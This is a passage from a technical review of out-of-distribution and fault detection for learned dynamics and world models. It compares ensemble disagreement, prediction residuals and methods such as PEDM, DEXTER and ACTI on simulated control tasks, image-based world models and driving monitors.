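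These results suggest that detecting many benchmark faults does not require a model of the dynamics. A learned detector should therefore outperform detectors based on simple statistics before anyone credits its success to what it has learned about the world.

Neither DEEDEE nor DEXTER uses the action, a weakness that these tests may not expose. A car that brakes gently at 1.5 m/s² on a dry road produces the same speeds as one that brakes hard on ice. If the policy often brakes gently, the icy stop can't be distinguished from a normal one by speed alone. A dynamics model that receives the brake command predicts 17 m/s for hard braking and 19.25 m/s for gentle braking.

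### Scores that rise in a normal run

Both studies calculated AUROC by comparing steps before the fault with steps after it in the same episode, which can credit a detector for errors that also grow in ordinary runs. For example, if a detector gives the four steps of a normal run scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, labeling the last two steps abnormal produces a perfect AUROC of 1, because both score higher than the first two.

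Matched-time evaluation removes this effect. For each faulty run, the researcher records a twin run with the same random seed and no fault, then compares scores from the same time steps. A score from step 300 of the faulty run is compared only with scores from the twin's later steps, not with those from its calm early steps. In the four-step example, the scores 3 and 4 are compared with another 3 and 4, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, the correct value when nothing has happened.

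*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors with and without matching on a simulated moon lander, using nine kinds of fault that began a third of the way through each run. One detector estimates how quickly trajectories that start close together move apart. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 with matching, and it scored 0.81 without matching on normal runs with an imaginary fault. PEDM's AUROC fell only from 0.94 to 0.87 and remained the highest of the eight. Ensemble disagreement scored 0.72.

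In their later study of ACTI, which calibrates prediction errors for each time step and averages them, Mittag and colleagues repeated the imaginary-fault check on 15 detectors. Eight, including PEDM and ACTI itself, appeared to detect the fault, although every run was normal. The effect could also have misled them about design. Giving the detector access to actions seemed to raise its AUROC by 0.09 in a pilot with a single policy and no matching, but the gain was 0.01 with matching and many policies.

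This casts some doubt on the exact scores in the DEXTER and DEEDEE studies, but probably not on PEDM's failure with correlated noise. If PEDM's errors tend to rise during a normal run, as they did on the moon lander, the unmatched comparison would have overstated its performance.

Matching has a limit when a fault changes what the system does. A lander with a jammed engine soon drifts to a place its twin never visits, so a detector can score well by recognising that the place is unusual. On the moon lander, the best detector for a stuck engine modelled only which states are common, so it detected the consequences of the fault without using any information about the engine.

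### Fifteen detectors in six environments

The ACTI study is the largest of these comparisons. Mittag and colleagues used the moon lander, the two-link pendulum Acrobot, a miniature version of the video game Breakout, and three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant and Humanoid. They trained ten policies in each environment, 60 in total, and fitted every detector separately for each policy, so the results do not depend on a single policy.

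To avoid choosing faults that suited their own detector, they also measured how much each fault changed the recorded data at increasing strengths before testing any detector. They then picked five strengths that produced from about 20 per cent to 100 per cent of the largest achievable effect. They excluded a fault from an environment if, for example, increasing its strength reduced its effect. The main results use only the four faults, out of nine, that passed in all six environments.

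The table shows five of the 15 detectors. Plain forward error is the prediction residual of a single network that predicts no variance. The false-positive rate is the share of normal steps that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of abnormal steps. Scoring time is in microseconds.

| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Detection delay | Scoring time per transition |
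|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 0.345 | 27.1 steps | 2.9 µs |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 0.206 | 46.4 steps | 18,439 µs |
| Plain forward error | 0.911 | 0.240 | 11.8 steps | 0.6 µs |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 0.220 | 12.5 steps | 222 µs |
| ACTI | 0.958 | 0.128 | 11.1 steps | 1.7 µs |

Ensemble disagreement measures how much several networks' predictions differ, while plain forward error measures how far one network's prediction is from the actual outcome. Comparing these two is most informative because both use simple one-step predictors and neither averages its score over time. In these tests, plain forward error had the higher AUROC in all six environments. It also had fewer false positives and a shorter detection delay overall, with a fifth as many parameters.

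PEDM uses both an ensemble and the observed outcome, yet its AUROC was only 0.006 higher than that of plain forward error. Its detection delay was slightly longer, and it took about 350 times as long to score a transition. Sampling many possible outcomes should help most when a normal action can lead to several different results, which may be rare in these environments.

The false-positive rates are too high for a practical alarm that must catch 95 per cent of abnormal steps. In a car that checks itself every half-second, or 120 times a minute, ACTI would raise about 15 false alarms a minute and ensemble disagreement about 41. Because one alarm is enough to reveal a lasting fault, an operator could set a higher threshold, but detection would take longer.

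The delays in the table come from such a higher threshold, which flags about 5 per cent of normal steps. An alarm that flagged 5 per cent of steps at random would go off after 20 steps on average, sooner than the average for disagreement. The comparison is rough, because real alarms tend to come in clusters. Mittag and colleagues also count a missed fault as a delay lasting until the end of the episode, so a few misses can raise the average considerably. The delays are therefore better for comparing detectors than for predicting how soon a real system would receive a useful warning.

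Few of these detectors are too slow for a car with half a second between checks. Speed matters more for a robot that runs its control loop 1,000 times a second, which leaves 1,000 µs per step. PEDM took up to 1,211 µs in the most demanding environment, and DEXTER took at least 4,354 µs in every environment. Mittag and colleagues timed the detectors on whole saved runs, and scoring single transitions as they arrive could take longer.

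### Why ACTI came first

ACTI had the highest AUROC in five of the six environments. On Acrobot, it came second to a variant that also scores how unusual each combination of state and action is. ACTI's lead was largest for weak faults. At the lowest of the five fault strengths, ACTI scored 0.923, PEDM 0.827, plain forward error 0.809 and DEXTER 0.780. At the higher strengths, the gap between ACTI and PEDM shrank to 0.01–0.02.

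Averaging over time probably explains much of this pattern, because a weak fault, like the damp road, shows only over several steps. At medium strength, averaging raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.040, about the same as its overall lead of 0.041 over PEDM, whose score was not averaged. Averaging PEDM's score too might therefore close much of the gap, so the benchmark does not show that ACTI's networks make better predictions.

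Averaging does not fully explain this, because DEXTER also uses a window of recent steps and did worse than PEDM on weak faults. Calibrating the errors for each time step added another 0.009 to ACTI's AUROC. Access to actions added only 0.010, perhaps because the policies nearly always took the same action in the same state, so the actions gave the model little extra information.

The reverse network did not measurably contribute to ACTI's lead. ACTI-Forward, the version without it, had an AUROC 0.002 higher, a difference well within what chance could produce. This null result is useful because Mittag and colleagues gave both versions equal capacity. Without this comparison, they would have credited ACTI's first place to the wrong part of the method.

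### Changes in the dynamics

Three of the four faults in the main results corrupt the observations. One adds random noise, one sets random readings to zero, and one shifts all the readings and makes them more variable. The researchers applied these three faults to saved runs, so the policy never reacted to the false readings. The fourth fault is a stuck actuator, which makes the machine repeat an old action or hold part of it fixed while the log records the new command.

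The ranking therefore mostly concerns corrupted inputs, which disagreement has a fair chance of detecting, so its lower score is stronger evidence against it than a failure on ice would be. However, corrupted readings also give residuals an advantage, because the false reading appears in the outcome as well as in the input. If a car brakes normally from 20 to 17 m/s but the speedometer then shows 23 m/s, the residual is immediately 6 m/s, even though the model's input and prediction were both correct.

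Eight further tests changed the dynamics directly, each in an environment where the fault had passed the screening. Amplified motion multiplies every change in the state by up to 2.5. Gradual amplification builds to the same level over several hundred steps. The last fault weakens an action's effect only when the action meets a particular condition, like brakes that fail only when the driver presses hard.

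| Fault | Environment | Disagreement | Plain forward error | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified motion | Moon lander | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Amplified motion | Acrobot | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Amplified motion | Breakout | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Gradual amplification | Moon lander | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Gradual amplification | Acrobot | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Gradual amplification | Breakout | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
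| Weakened action | Acrobot | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Weakened action | Breakout | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

On the moon lander and Acrobot, ensemble disagreement performed close to chance, while both detectors that use the outcome did better, as expected from the icy road example. PEDM also clearly outperformed plain forward error in these two environments, so its ensemble was more useful here than in the main results.

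Amplified motion in Breakout is the exception, probably because the fault made the inputs themselves unusual. In this environment, the researchers applied the fault to the processed observations rather than to the game's physics. A detector that measures only a state's distance from the average training state scored 0.84 on the same test, compared with 0.55 on the moon lander and 0.54 on Acrobot. That detector uses neither the action nor the outcome, so it could succeed only because the states had become unusual. Disagreement can therefore detect a change in the dynamics when the change quickly produces unfamiliar inputs.

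For amplified motion, ACTI scored 0.81 on the moon lander and 0.96 on Acrobot, about the same as PEDM. Its clearest success was on the weakened action in Breakout, where it scored 0.89 and PEDM scored 0.60. No detector scored above 0.65 on the same kind of fault in Acrobot.

Delayed observations remain hard for every method. This fault replaces each reading with one from up to ten steps earlier, so each reading is real and looks normal by itself. In a car cruising at a steady 20 m/s, a delayed speedometer shows the correct speed, and the fault becomes visible only when the driver brakes and the reading lags. On the moon lander, PEDM scored highest at 0.73, followed by plain forward error at 0.69, while disagreement scored 0.52. In Breakout, DEXTER with a CUSUM alarm scored highest at 0.72, while PEDM scored 0.54 and disagreement 0.49.

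The screening excluded delayed observations and weakened actions from four of the six environments each, so there is little evidence on either type of fault. All the environments were simulated, and every fault occurred alone and began abruptly at a fixed time.

### A test for all three camps

MC-dropout was not among the 15 detectors. It has been compared with ensembles mainly in the 2021 benchmark and in the small tests by Sedlmeier and colleagues, in which its scores had no clear relation to how far the situation had changed. None of these shared benchmarks compares it with prediction errors. It probably shares ensembles' weakness on dynamics shifts, but its rank on corrupted or unfamiliar inputs is unknown.

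A fair test could take all three signals from the same networks. Researchers would train five dynamics models with dropout, then compute the spread among the five with dropout off, the spread of repeated passes through one of them with dropout on, and that same model's prediction error. They would also train a set of models without dropout, in case dropout made the predictions worse. They would calibrate every score and average it over time in the same way, so that differences in processing could not explain the results. They would then compare the scores at matched times over many policies.

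The results would depend as much on the choice of faults as on the choice of detectors. The test should include unfamiliar inputs with unchanged dynamics (the car at 45 m/s), familiar inputs with changed dynamics (the car on ice), and sensor faults with correlated noise and delays. Researchers should report results for each group separately, because a single average would mostly reflect how many faults of each kind the test included.

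Even that test would cover only alarms raised after an action. Ensembles and MC-dropout can also warn a planner before it acts, but no benchmark of alarms measures that ability. Testing it would require scoring the steps of imagined rollouts, then running the same actions in the simulator to see which predictions were wrong, as Lu and colleagues did for ensembles. The prediction residual could not be tested this way, because computing it requires the outcome the planner is trying to predict.

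## Whether disagreement still works in world models built from images

Most of the evidence for ensembles comes from models that predict physical quantities, such as speed. In a world model built from images, the ensemble members instead disagree about the next latent state. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats high disagreement as a sign of extrapolation in world models generally, and Berger and colleagues test whether that assumption holds for latent states.

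Two uses of disagreement depend on the assumption in different ways. A planner needs disagreement to grow as an imagined rollout goes wrong, so that it can discount the rollout or cut it short. A robot already in motion needs disagreement to grow when the floor becomes slippery.

### Learned and frozen encoders

Dreamer-type models learn their encoder and their dynamics together. Their latent state combines a running summary of past images and actions with a random part that the model samples at every step. Training adjusts the whole system to reconstruct images, predict rewards and make the next latent state easy to predict, so the training data shape the latent space.

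DINO-WM, a world model for robot planning, uses the pretrained general-purpose vision network DINOv2 as a frozen encoder and trains only a predictor on the robot's data. DINOv2 divides each frame into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The predictor outputs a single next latent state with no variance, so users who want a measure of uncertainty have to add one, usually by training several predictors.

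Errors in either kind of latent space have no physical units, and the same latent error may come from a misplaced leg or a slightly wrong floor colour. Berger and colleagues, like Khan and Šiljak, therefore trained an extra network to estimate physical positions from latent states, and compared its estimates with the simulator's true positions.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar ground

Berger and colleagues trained Dreamer-type models on four simulated control tasks. One was swinging up a pole on a cart, and the other three were making jointed robots run or hop. They did five training runs per task, each with an ensemble of five one-step predictors. They scored disagreement much as MACURA does, the algorithm that cuts rollouts short when ensemble members diverge.

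From each run they picked ten familiar starting states, where the ensemble disagreed least, and ten unfamiliar ones, where it disagreed most. The world model predicted ten rollouts of 50 steps from each state, with the trained policy choosing actions from the predicted states. A simulator ran the same actions from the same starting point to give the true positions of the robot's body.

In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar states, while the error in body position kept growing. From familiar states, disagreement stayed low and flat, although the error also grew. A penalty based on disagreement would have been small for the late steps, even though they were inaccurate.

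The way the starting states were chosen may explain part of the fall in disagreement after unfamiliar starts. If disagreement is extreme in one state, it will usually be less extreme in the next, whatever the model does. The same effect should have made disagreement rise after familiar starts, but it stayed flat, so the familiar states are the stronger evidence. The models were also not simply bad at prediction, because their error stayed low from familiar states and shrank from unfamiliar ones when they received a real image before every step.

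Berger and colleagues attribute the pattern to an attractor, a region of latent space that draws in rollouts from elsewhere. They projected the latent states onto two dimensions and plotted the direction in which the model moves each one. Rollouts from unfamiliar states bent back towards frequently visited paths. By contrast, a probabilistic ensemble that predicts HalfCheetah's joint angles and speeds directly became unstable when started from an unfamiliar state.

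Suppose a camera-based model of a car was trained only on speeds up to 30 m/s, and a rollout starts at 45 m/s with gentle braking. If the third imagined state already looks like a car at 28 m/s while the real car is still travelling at more than 40 m/s, the ensemble members will agree closely from then on, because they have all learned what happens at 28 m/s.

The evidence for the attractor is qualitative, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge, and a two-dimensional projection can make separate paths appear to meet. The policy may also contribute, because it chose each action from the imagined state and so could steer the imagined robot back to a familiar gait while the simulated robot stumbled. The policy is unlikely to be the whole cause, because a policy also chose the actions for the HalfCheetah ensemble, whose predictions did not settle down.

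The imagined rollouts also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave for the same actions. A trained policy gathers much of its data while performing well, so the states best covered by the model's training data tend to have high rewards. A rollout that drifts towards these states has low disagreement and a high predicted reward, a combination that a disagreement penalty is supposed to prevent. Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how these models learn their latent space, and doubt that a better uncertainty score alone would fix it.

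An ensemble can also fail because its members converge on nearly identical predictions. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) reports that this happened to an ensemble of Dreamer priors, the networks that predict the next latent state.

### Ranking errors near the training data and far from it

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested five predictors that shared a frozen DINOv2 encoder on a simulated running robot. Their disagreement ranked the errors in predicted features well when the situations and actions came from a policy for the task (rank correlation 0.678), but not when they came from random behaviour (0.027, indistinguishable from zero). When Vakalis varied the starting situation and the future actions separately, the correlation weakened as either moved away from the training data.

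These are input shifts, which disagreement should handle best. Disagreement might still rise on average far from the data and serve as a crude warning. But a planner comparing several unfamiliar plans needs them ranked by how badly the model predicts each one, and disagreement did not provide that ranking.

One remedy is to combine disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. Within this family of models, giving the two equal weight raised the rank correlation by 0.024. Vakalis then applied the same formula, without refitting it, to two other families: TD-MPC2, which learns its latent states partly by predicting rewards, and LeWorldModel, which learns its encoder and predictor together from video alone.

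| Score | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement alone | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Disagreement and distance combined | 0.756 | 0.388 |
| Distance alone | 0.521 | 0.140 |

Adding distance to disagreement made the ranking slightly worse in both families, including in every LeWorldModel run. Disagreement alone remained informative, even though these tests included situations and actions far from the training data. The near-zero correlation in the frozen-encoder models is therefore not a general rule.

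A good ranking of feature errors can still miss the error that matters to a planner. Vakalis tested how well three LeWorldModel checkpoints predicted the effect of different actions on the robot's speed five steps later. Across all features, the predicted change pointed in nearly the right direction (cosine similarity 0.85 to 0.89), but the part that encodes speed pointed in an almost unrelated direction and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Predicting that the actions had no effect would have been more accurate. The frozen-encoder models failed less severely, mostly by predicting too small an effect.

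Vakalis also found partial support for an attractor. In the frozen-encoder models, predicted futures moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories. But the full pattern Vakalis had specified in advance did not appear.

### Better policies from filtered rollouts

The strongest evidence that disagreement works in image-based models comes from policy learning. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) added five small networks to DreamerV3. Each network predicts the encoder's output for the next image, and the variance of their predictions is the uncertainty score. The policy receives a bonus for reaching uncertain states, as in Plan2Explore, and a filter removes the least reliable imagined rollouts before the policy learns from them.

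The filter flags a step t of a rollout if

uₜ > μₜ + 2σₜ

where uₜ is the disagreement at that step, and μₜ and σₜ are the running mean and standard deviation of disagreement at the same depth in other rollouts. It discards the whole rollout if at least a quarter of the steps have flags. In a 20-step rollout, for example, one uncertain moment is acceptable but five flagged steps are too many.

On a highway task in CARLA, the full method earned an average reward of 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3, and drove 502 metres instead of 391. Its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449, but about equal per metre driven. On six robot-control tasks, the average score rose from 457 to 608. Liu and colleagues chose these six because DreamerV3 did much worse on them from images than from physical states, so the tasks probably left more room for improvement than usual.

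Liu and colleagues also tested the filter without the exploration bonus, and it still outperformed DreamerV3 on the highway, so the bonus probably does not account for all of these gains. The filter and the bonus together did best. Setting a separate threshold for each rollout depth also worked better than using a single threshold for every step, which suggests that disagreement carried some information beyond the length of the rollout.

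Average disagreement rose with depth on all four groups of benchmarks for Liu and colleagues, but fell or stayed flat for Berger and colleagues. One possible explanation is the exploration bonus, which trains the policy to seek out uncertain states and so counteracts any pull towards familiar ones. The ensembles also had different targets. Liu and colleagues predicted the encoding of the next image, which worked better for them than predicting the next latent state, while Berger and colleagues predicted the recurrent part of the next latent state.

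The results are compatible because a filter can improve learning by removing a few bad rollouts, even if many inaccurate ones pass through. Liu and colleagues measured the policy's reward but did not check whether the discarded rollouts were less accurate than the ones they kept. They also did not compare the filter with discarding the same number of rollouts at random.

### A slippery floor and a change of lighting

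Khan and Šiljak tested whether disagreement detects a change in the world itself. They used DINO-WM on Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. The predictor receives the last three frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and the next action. Its only direct information about the block comes from the images.

They trained three ensemble members and ran 200 pairs of rollouts. The two rollouts in each pair were identical until one was changed partway through. They used the monitoring setting, in which the model predicts one step at a time from real frames, so that the change could reach its input. The table gives the ratio of each quantity after the change to its value in the unchanged rollout, so 1 means no response. Surprise is the prediction residual in latent space.

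| Change | Physical error | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Higher friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the block kept sliding when it would normally have stopped. The error in its predicted position nearly tripled, while disagreement fell by almost a quarter. An alarm threshold that flagged 5 per cent of ordinary rollouts flagged only 2 per cent of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its normal level, more than any physical change did. The shove could not affect disagreement at first because it was not yet in the input. Two steps later the displaced block was in view, but disagreement had fallen to 0.74 times its normal level.

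Disagreement usually rose when the block moved faster, so Khan and Šiljak checked whether changes in movement could explain why it fell on the slippery floor. The block moved almost twice as far per step there, which should have raised disagreement. When they compared only steps with similar movement, disagreement still fell in every group. Cao and Bansal likewise note that disagreement can stay small when predictions are inaccurate.

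Surprise also had a blind spot. When the pusher responded sluggishly to commands, neither surprise nor disagreement changed.

In familiar conditions, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with physical error one step ahead, but this fell to 0.22 by step 15 of an imagined rollout. Disagreement and error both grow as the rollout gets longer, so pooling all the steps overstates how well disagreement predicts error. The step number alone ranked the pooled errors equally well.

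These rollouts did not reproduce the attractor. Disagreement rose roughly in a straight line over 50 steps, although it became a poor predictor of which rollouts were wrong. Khan and Šiljak used fixed action sequences, so no policy could steer the imagined block back to familiar states, and their encoder did not learn from the task. Either difference might explain the attractor's absence. One result with unfamiliar actions does resemble it. By step 10, physical error was 2.6 times its normal level but disagreement was only 1.2 times its normal level, and by step 50 disagreement was lower than with familiar actions.

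### What the predictor reads

Disagreement might miss the slippery floor because the frozen encoder discards the evidence. To test this, Khan and Šiljak trained a classifier to tell slippery rollouts from normal ones using the same latent states the predictor receives. It reached an AUROC of 0.77, so the encoder keeps at least part of the evidence. The classifier may have recognised where the block ended up rather than how it moved, and Khan and Šiljak say a further control is needed to rule this out.

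They then tested whether the predictor uses the block's motion. They changed the two earlier frames in its three-frame history and kept the current frame and the action real. In one version they replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, so the block appeared to have been at rest. In another they took the earlier frames from a different rollout.

On the slippery floor, the block typically travelled 46 pixels over the three real frames, more than a third of its width. Removing that motion barely changed the prediction error, which fell by 2.5 per cent for the released DINO-WM model and rose by 2 to 3 per cent for the three ensemble members. Substituting frames from another rollout raised the error by 6 to 65 per cent across the models and floors tested. The predictions therefore depend on what the earlier frames contain, but hardly at all on how the block moved between them.

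Khan and Šiljak trace this to the training data. On the normal floor the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current frame and the action almost determine the next frame. Every training episode also had the same friction. A predictor could fit these data without learning to estimate the block's motion or infer friction from it.

Ensemble disagreement cannot detect a change in a part of the input that no member uses. Let x be the full input and r(x) the part that the members use, so that member m predicts gₘ(r(x)). If a block at rest and a sliding block have the same r(x), each member makes the same prediction for both, so the spread among members is also the same, even if their predictions differ from one another. New random starts or different data samples change the functions gₘ, but if r stays the same, the spread still cannot distinguish the two cases.

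This explains why disagreement doesn't rise, but not why it falls. It may fall because a sliding block often moves away from the pusher. In training, a block that nothing touches stays still, so the ensemble members may all confidently predict that the sliding block will stop.

Ensemble members could still disagree on the slippery floor if one used the block's motion and the others ignored it. This might happen with members that have different architectures or training data, but probably not with members that differ only in their random initialization. Khan and Šiljak expect that training with varied friction would fix this failure, but a predictor would still not need to represent anything else that stayed constant during training.

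A study of simpler tasks supports their explanation of the training data. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) cut the visual history of two models from three frames to one on a task that involves swinging up a pole on a cart. With three frames, the error in velocities read from the latent states was 10 to 11 per cent of the error from randomly shuffled answers. With one frame, it was about 130 per cent, no better than guessing. These models do use motion, perhaps because a pole keeps swinging when nothing pushes it, so its next position depends on its speed.

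The models still lost some information about velocity. Supplying the true velocities raised the accuracy of TD-MPC2's ten-step latent predictions from 30 to 81 per cent, where 100 per cent is a perfect match with the latent states from real images. LeWorldModel improved from 97 to more than 99 per cent. DreamerV3 got worse, possibly because the extra input reached only the part of the model that processes observations, not the part that predicts.

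### Results from four other world models

In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty scores across four image-based models. In one test they opened a sealed door in a maze and checked whether a score was higher in the new room than in familiar ones. In another they replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones and measured how much the score rose. The maze column gives AUROCs. The other columns give the score under random actions divided by the score under the original actions, across four environments, so 1 means the score did not change.

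| World model | New room, ensemble | Random actions, ensemble | Random actions, MC-dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.33 | 0.91–1.04 | 0.99–1.07 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.33 | 0.96–1.33 | 0.96–1.31 |
| EMERALD | 0.83 | 1.01–1.72 | 0.05–0.97 |
| OC-STORM | 0.59 | 0.86–4.18 | 0.61–4.37 |

The ensembles here are small networks added to a trained model. For DreamerV3, Wen and colleagues also tried an ensemble of three complete models, which did worse in the new room, with an AUROC of 0.21. Disagreement detected the room well only with EMERALD, which predicts latent states with a transformer instead of a recurrent network. MC-dropout is rarely tested on image-based models, and it was no more reliable here. With EMERALD, the spread of its predictions shrank under random actions in all four environments.

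Latent surprise also failed in the new room, with AUROCs between 0.24 and 0.52. Many were well below 0.5, which means surprise tended to be lower in the new room than in the familiar ones. The room had the same walls as the rest of the maze and may have been easier to predict. Comparing different rooms mixes the effects of novelty and difficulty, as does comparing late and early steps in an unmatched benchmark.

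Wen and colleagues compared these scores with their own method, which trains a world model to estimate how much experience supports each prediction. Their method scored 0.77 to 0.96 in the new room. In a separate test, they discarded the fifth of imagined steps that their method rated least reliable, and the average error of the rest fell. Discarding the deepest steps instead reduced the error about as much, which agrees with Khan and Šiljak's result for counting steps. Their score showed a clear advantage only when they compared steps at the same depth.

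### Other signals from a frozen model

If a predictor has no variance and its ensemble misses changes in the dynamics, a robot can still compare predictions with outcomes. In *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for faults that distort a robot's commands, such as a rotated axis or a weakened motor. They point out that the ordinary residual, the difference between prediction and outcome, can miss such faults. A weakened motor moves the robot less, and small movements are easier to predict, so the residual may shrink. This could explain why surprise did not respond to Khan and Šiljak's sluggish pusher.

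Their method keeps only the part of the residual that a command fault could produce. For each type of fault, it computes the direction J in which the model's prediction would move if the fault were present. The score is

s = JᵀΣ⁻¹r

where r is the residual and Σ describes the model's normal errors.

Suppose a latent state has 200 dimensions with independent errors, and a fault shifts the error in one dimension by one standard deviation at every step. Over 20 steps, the summed error in that dimension shifts by 4.5 standard deviations. The sum of squared errors across all 200 dimensions over the same 20 steps rises by only 0.22 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from noise.

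On DINO-WM, all 113 sets of faulty commands triggered the alarm, including 98 on Push-T, and no normal set did. Each alarm pooled data from 50 episodes with the same fault, so a single robot would have to wait longer for an alarm. The method also needs a list of possible faults in advance. A slippery floor does not change the commands, and its effects may not fall along the directions the score measures.

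A planner that needs an estimate before it acts cannot use either kind of residual. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning*, provide one without an ensemble by training a network that takes the world model's prediction and outputs a heatmap of where each point on an object will actually end up. The training examples pair the world model's rollouts with what happened in the recorded data, so the network learns how the model tends to go wrong.

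In a block-lifting task, a planner succeeded in 86.3 per cent of episodes when it used the full heatmaps and 73.5 per cent when it used only the peak of each. The heatmaps were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that their spread helped. But the network learned from ordinary conditions. Before a robot's first push on a slippery floor, the network would receive the same input as on a normal floor and produce the same heatmaps.

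### Experiments that would settle the dispute

Khan and Šiljak provide the most direct evidence about dynamics shifts, but it comes from one task and three ensemble members, each trained for about 5 per cent as many steps as the released model. More training would change how much the members disagree, and therefore the share of rollouts that set off an alarm. It is less likely to make the members use the block's motion, since the fully trained model did not use it either. The simulator was deterministic, so the study does not cover noisy environments.

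A stronger test would train one full-size ensemble on data with a single friction value and another on data with many, then test both on a change absent from both datasets, such as a heavier block. If disagreement rose only in the ensemble trained on varied friction, the failure would be due mainly to the training data. Khan and Šiljak propose testing predictors that receive the block's motion or infer the dynamics from recent history. As a control, they would vary the encoders and starting conditions of ordinary ensemble members. They also suggest repeating the work on V-JEPA 2-AC, another model with a frozen encoder.

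To investigate what causes the attractor, researchers could run a Dreamer-type model and DINO-WM on the same task, first with fixed actions and then with actions chosen by a policy. They should choose unfamiliar starting states by altering the simulator, not by looking for high disagreement. If disagreement fell only when a policy chose the actions, the policy would be largely responsible. If it also fell under fixed actions, but only in the Dreamer-type model, the learned latent space would be the more likely cause.

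Liu and colleagues' filter needs a simpler check. Researchers could replay the discarded and retained rollouts in the simulator and compare their errors at each depth. They could then train another policy after discarding the same number of rollouts at random.

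## How well the signals work in driving

Almost every camera image from a moving car is new in some respect, but the difference rarely matters. A detector for driving has to distinguish the few unfamiliar things that should change how the car drives, such as a ladder in the lane, from the many harmless ones, such as a new billboard. Push-T contains one pusher and one block, so a detector there has little harmless novelty to ignore.

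Hazards are also rare. If a car meets one hazard in ten hours, a detector that checks every half-second with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent will raise about 720 false alarms in that time. The warning must also come early enough for the car to stop. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 33 metres to stop on a dry road, so it must start braking while the obstacle is at least 1.7 seconds away.

### Unfamiliar scenes and unsafe ones

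A score that detects novelty well can predict failures badly, and vice versa. A novelty detector should flag every scene that is unlike the training data, whereas a failure predictor should flag only scenes, familiar or not, in which the car is about to crash, leave the road or act inappropriately.

McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, measured the difference with a small remote-controlled car. They collected training data in one building and tested on recordings from another, with different corridors, floors and walls. A network predicted the time to the next collision from a camera image and a planned series of steering commands. The car asked for human help if

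μ − βσ < 2 seconds

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted time over 100 random samples, and β sets how cautious the car is. McAllister and colleagues assumed that help always prevented the crash. As a pure novelty detector, they also tried asking for help whenever a generative model of the training images rated the current image as improbable.

The table shows the share of crashes averted when the car drove itself 50 per cent and 90 per cent of the time.

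| Signal | Autonomous 50% of the time | Autonomous 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable image | 23.6% | 7.6% |
| Single network, no uncertainty | 85.3% | 50.7% |
| Concrete dropout | 82.0% | 56.8% |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 89.6% | 65.2% |
| Concrete dropout with redrawn images | 88.9% | 56.6% |
| Bootstrapped ensemble with redrawn images | 91.4% | 64.0% |

Image novelty averted fewer crashes than asking for help at random, which would avert about half of them if the car asked half of the time. The strangest images in the new building must have come mostly from moments when the car was in no danger. The ensemble beat the single network at both settings, but dropout beat the single network only when the car could rarely ask for help.

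The last two rows give results for McAllister and colleagues' proposal, which redraws an unfamiliar image as several familiar ones. An encoder trained only on the first building compresses the image, and a decoder turns samples of the resulting code into images that resemble the training data. The collision network then makes a prediction for each. If a wall has an unfamiliar colour, the redrawn walls may differ in colour but give the same time to collision, so σ stays low. If an unfamiliar object is in the way, the redrawn images may show different things in its place, and σ rises. Redrawing the images raised dropout's result by 7 percentage points when the car often requested help, but did not improve it at 90 per cent autonomy, where a practical system would have to operate.

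When a scene deserves attention, whether the car is behaving badly still depends on what it does, because stopping may be right and continuing wrong. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) therefore judge the action and the scene together in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, receives a video that ends before the outcome and predicts what the car should do. The monitor compares this prediction with the path the car then takes. The comparison resembles a prediction residual, but the model predicts the right action instead of the next state.

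On 235 generated clips, this monitor caught 77 per cent of the inappropriate actions, compared with 54 per cent for a version that assessed each video in a single step. Its false-alarm rate was also higher, 12 per cent compared with 7. Adejumo and colleagues call the monitor exploratory, and the generated clips, which came from 15 families of scenarios, are very different from real traffic.

### Signals from recent driving planners

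Many driving systems now use an end-to-end planner, a network that turns sensor data directly into a planned path. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested whether the internal codes of one such planner, VAD, can be used to detect bad plans. A plan counted as bad if it strayed more than 2 metres on average from the human driver's path or led to a collision with another road user. A density score, which is high when a code is improbable, detected these plans with an AUROC of 0.526, little better than guessing.

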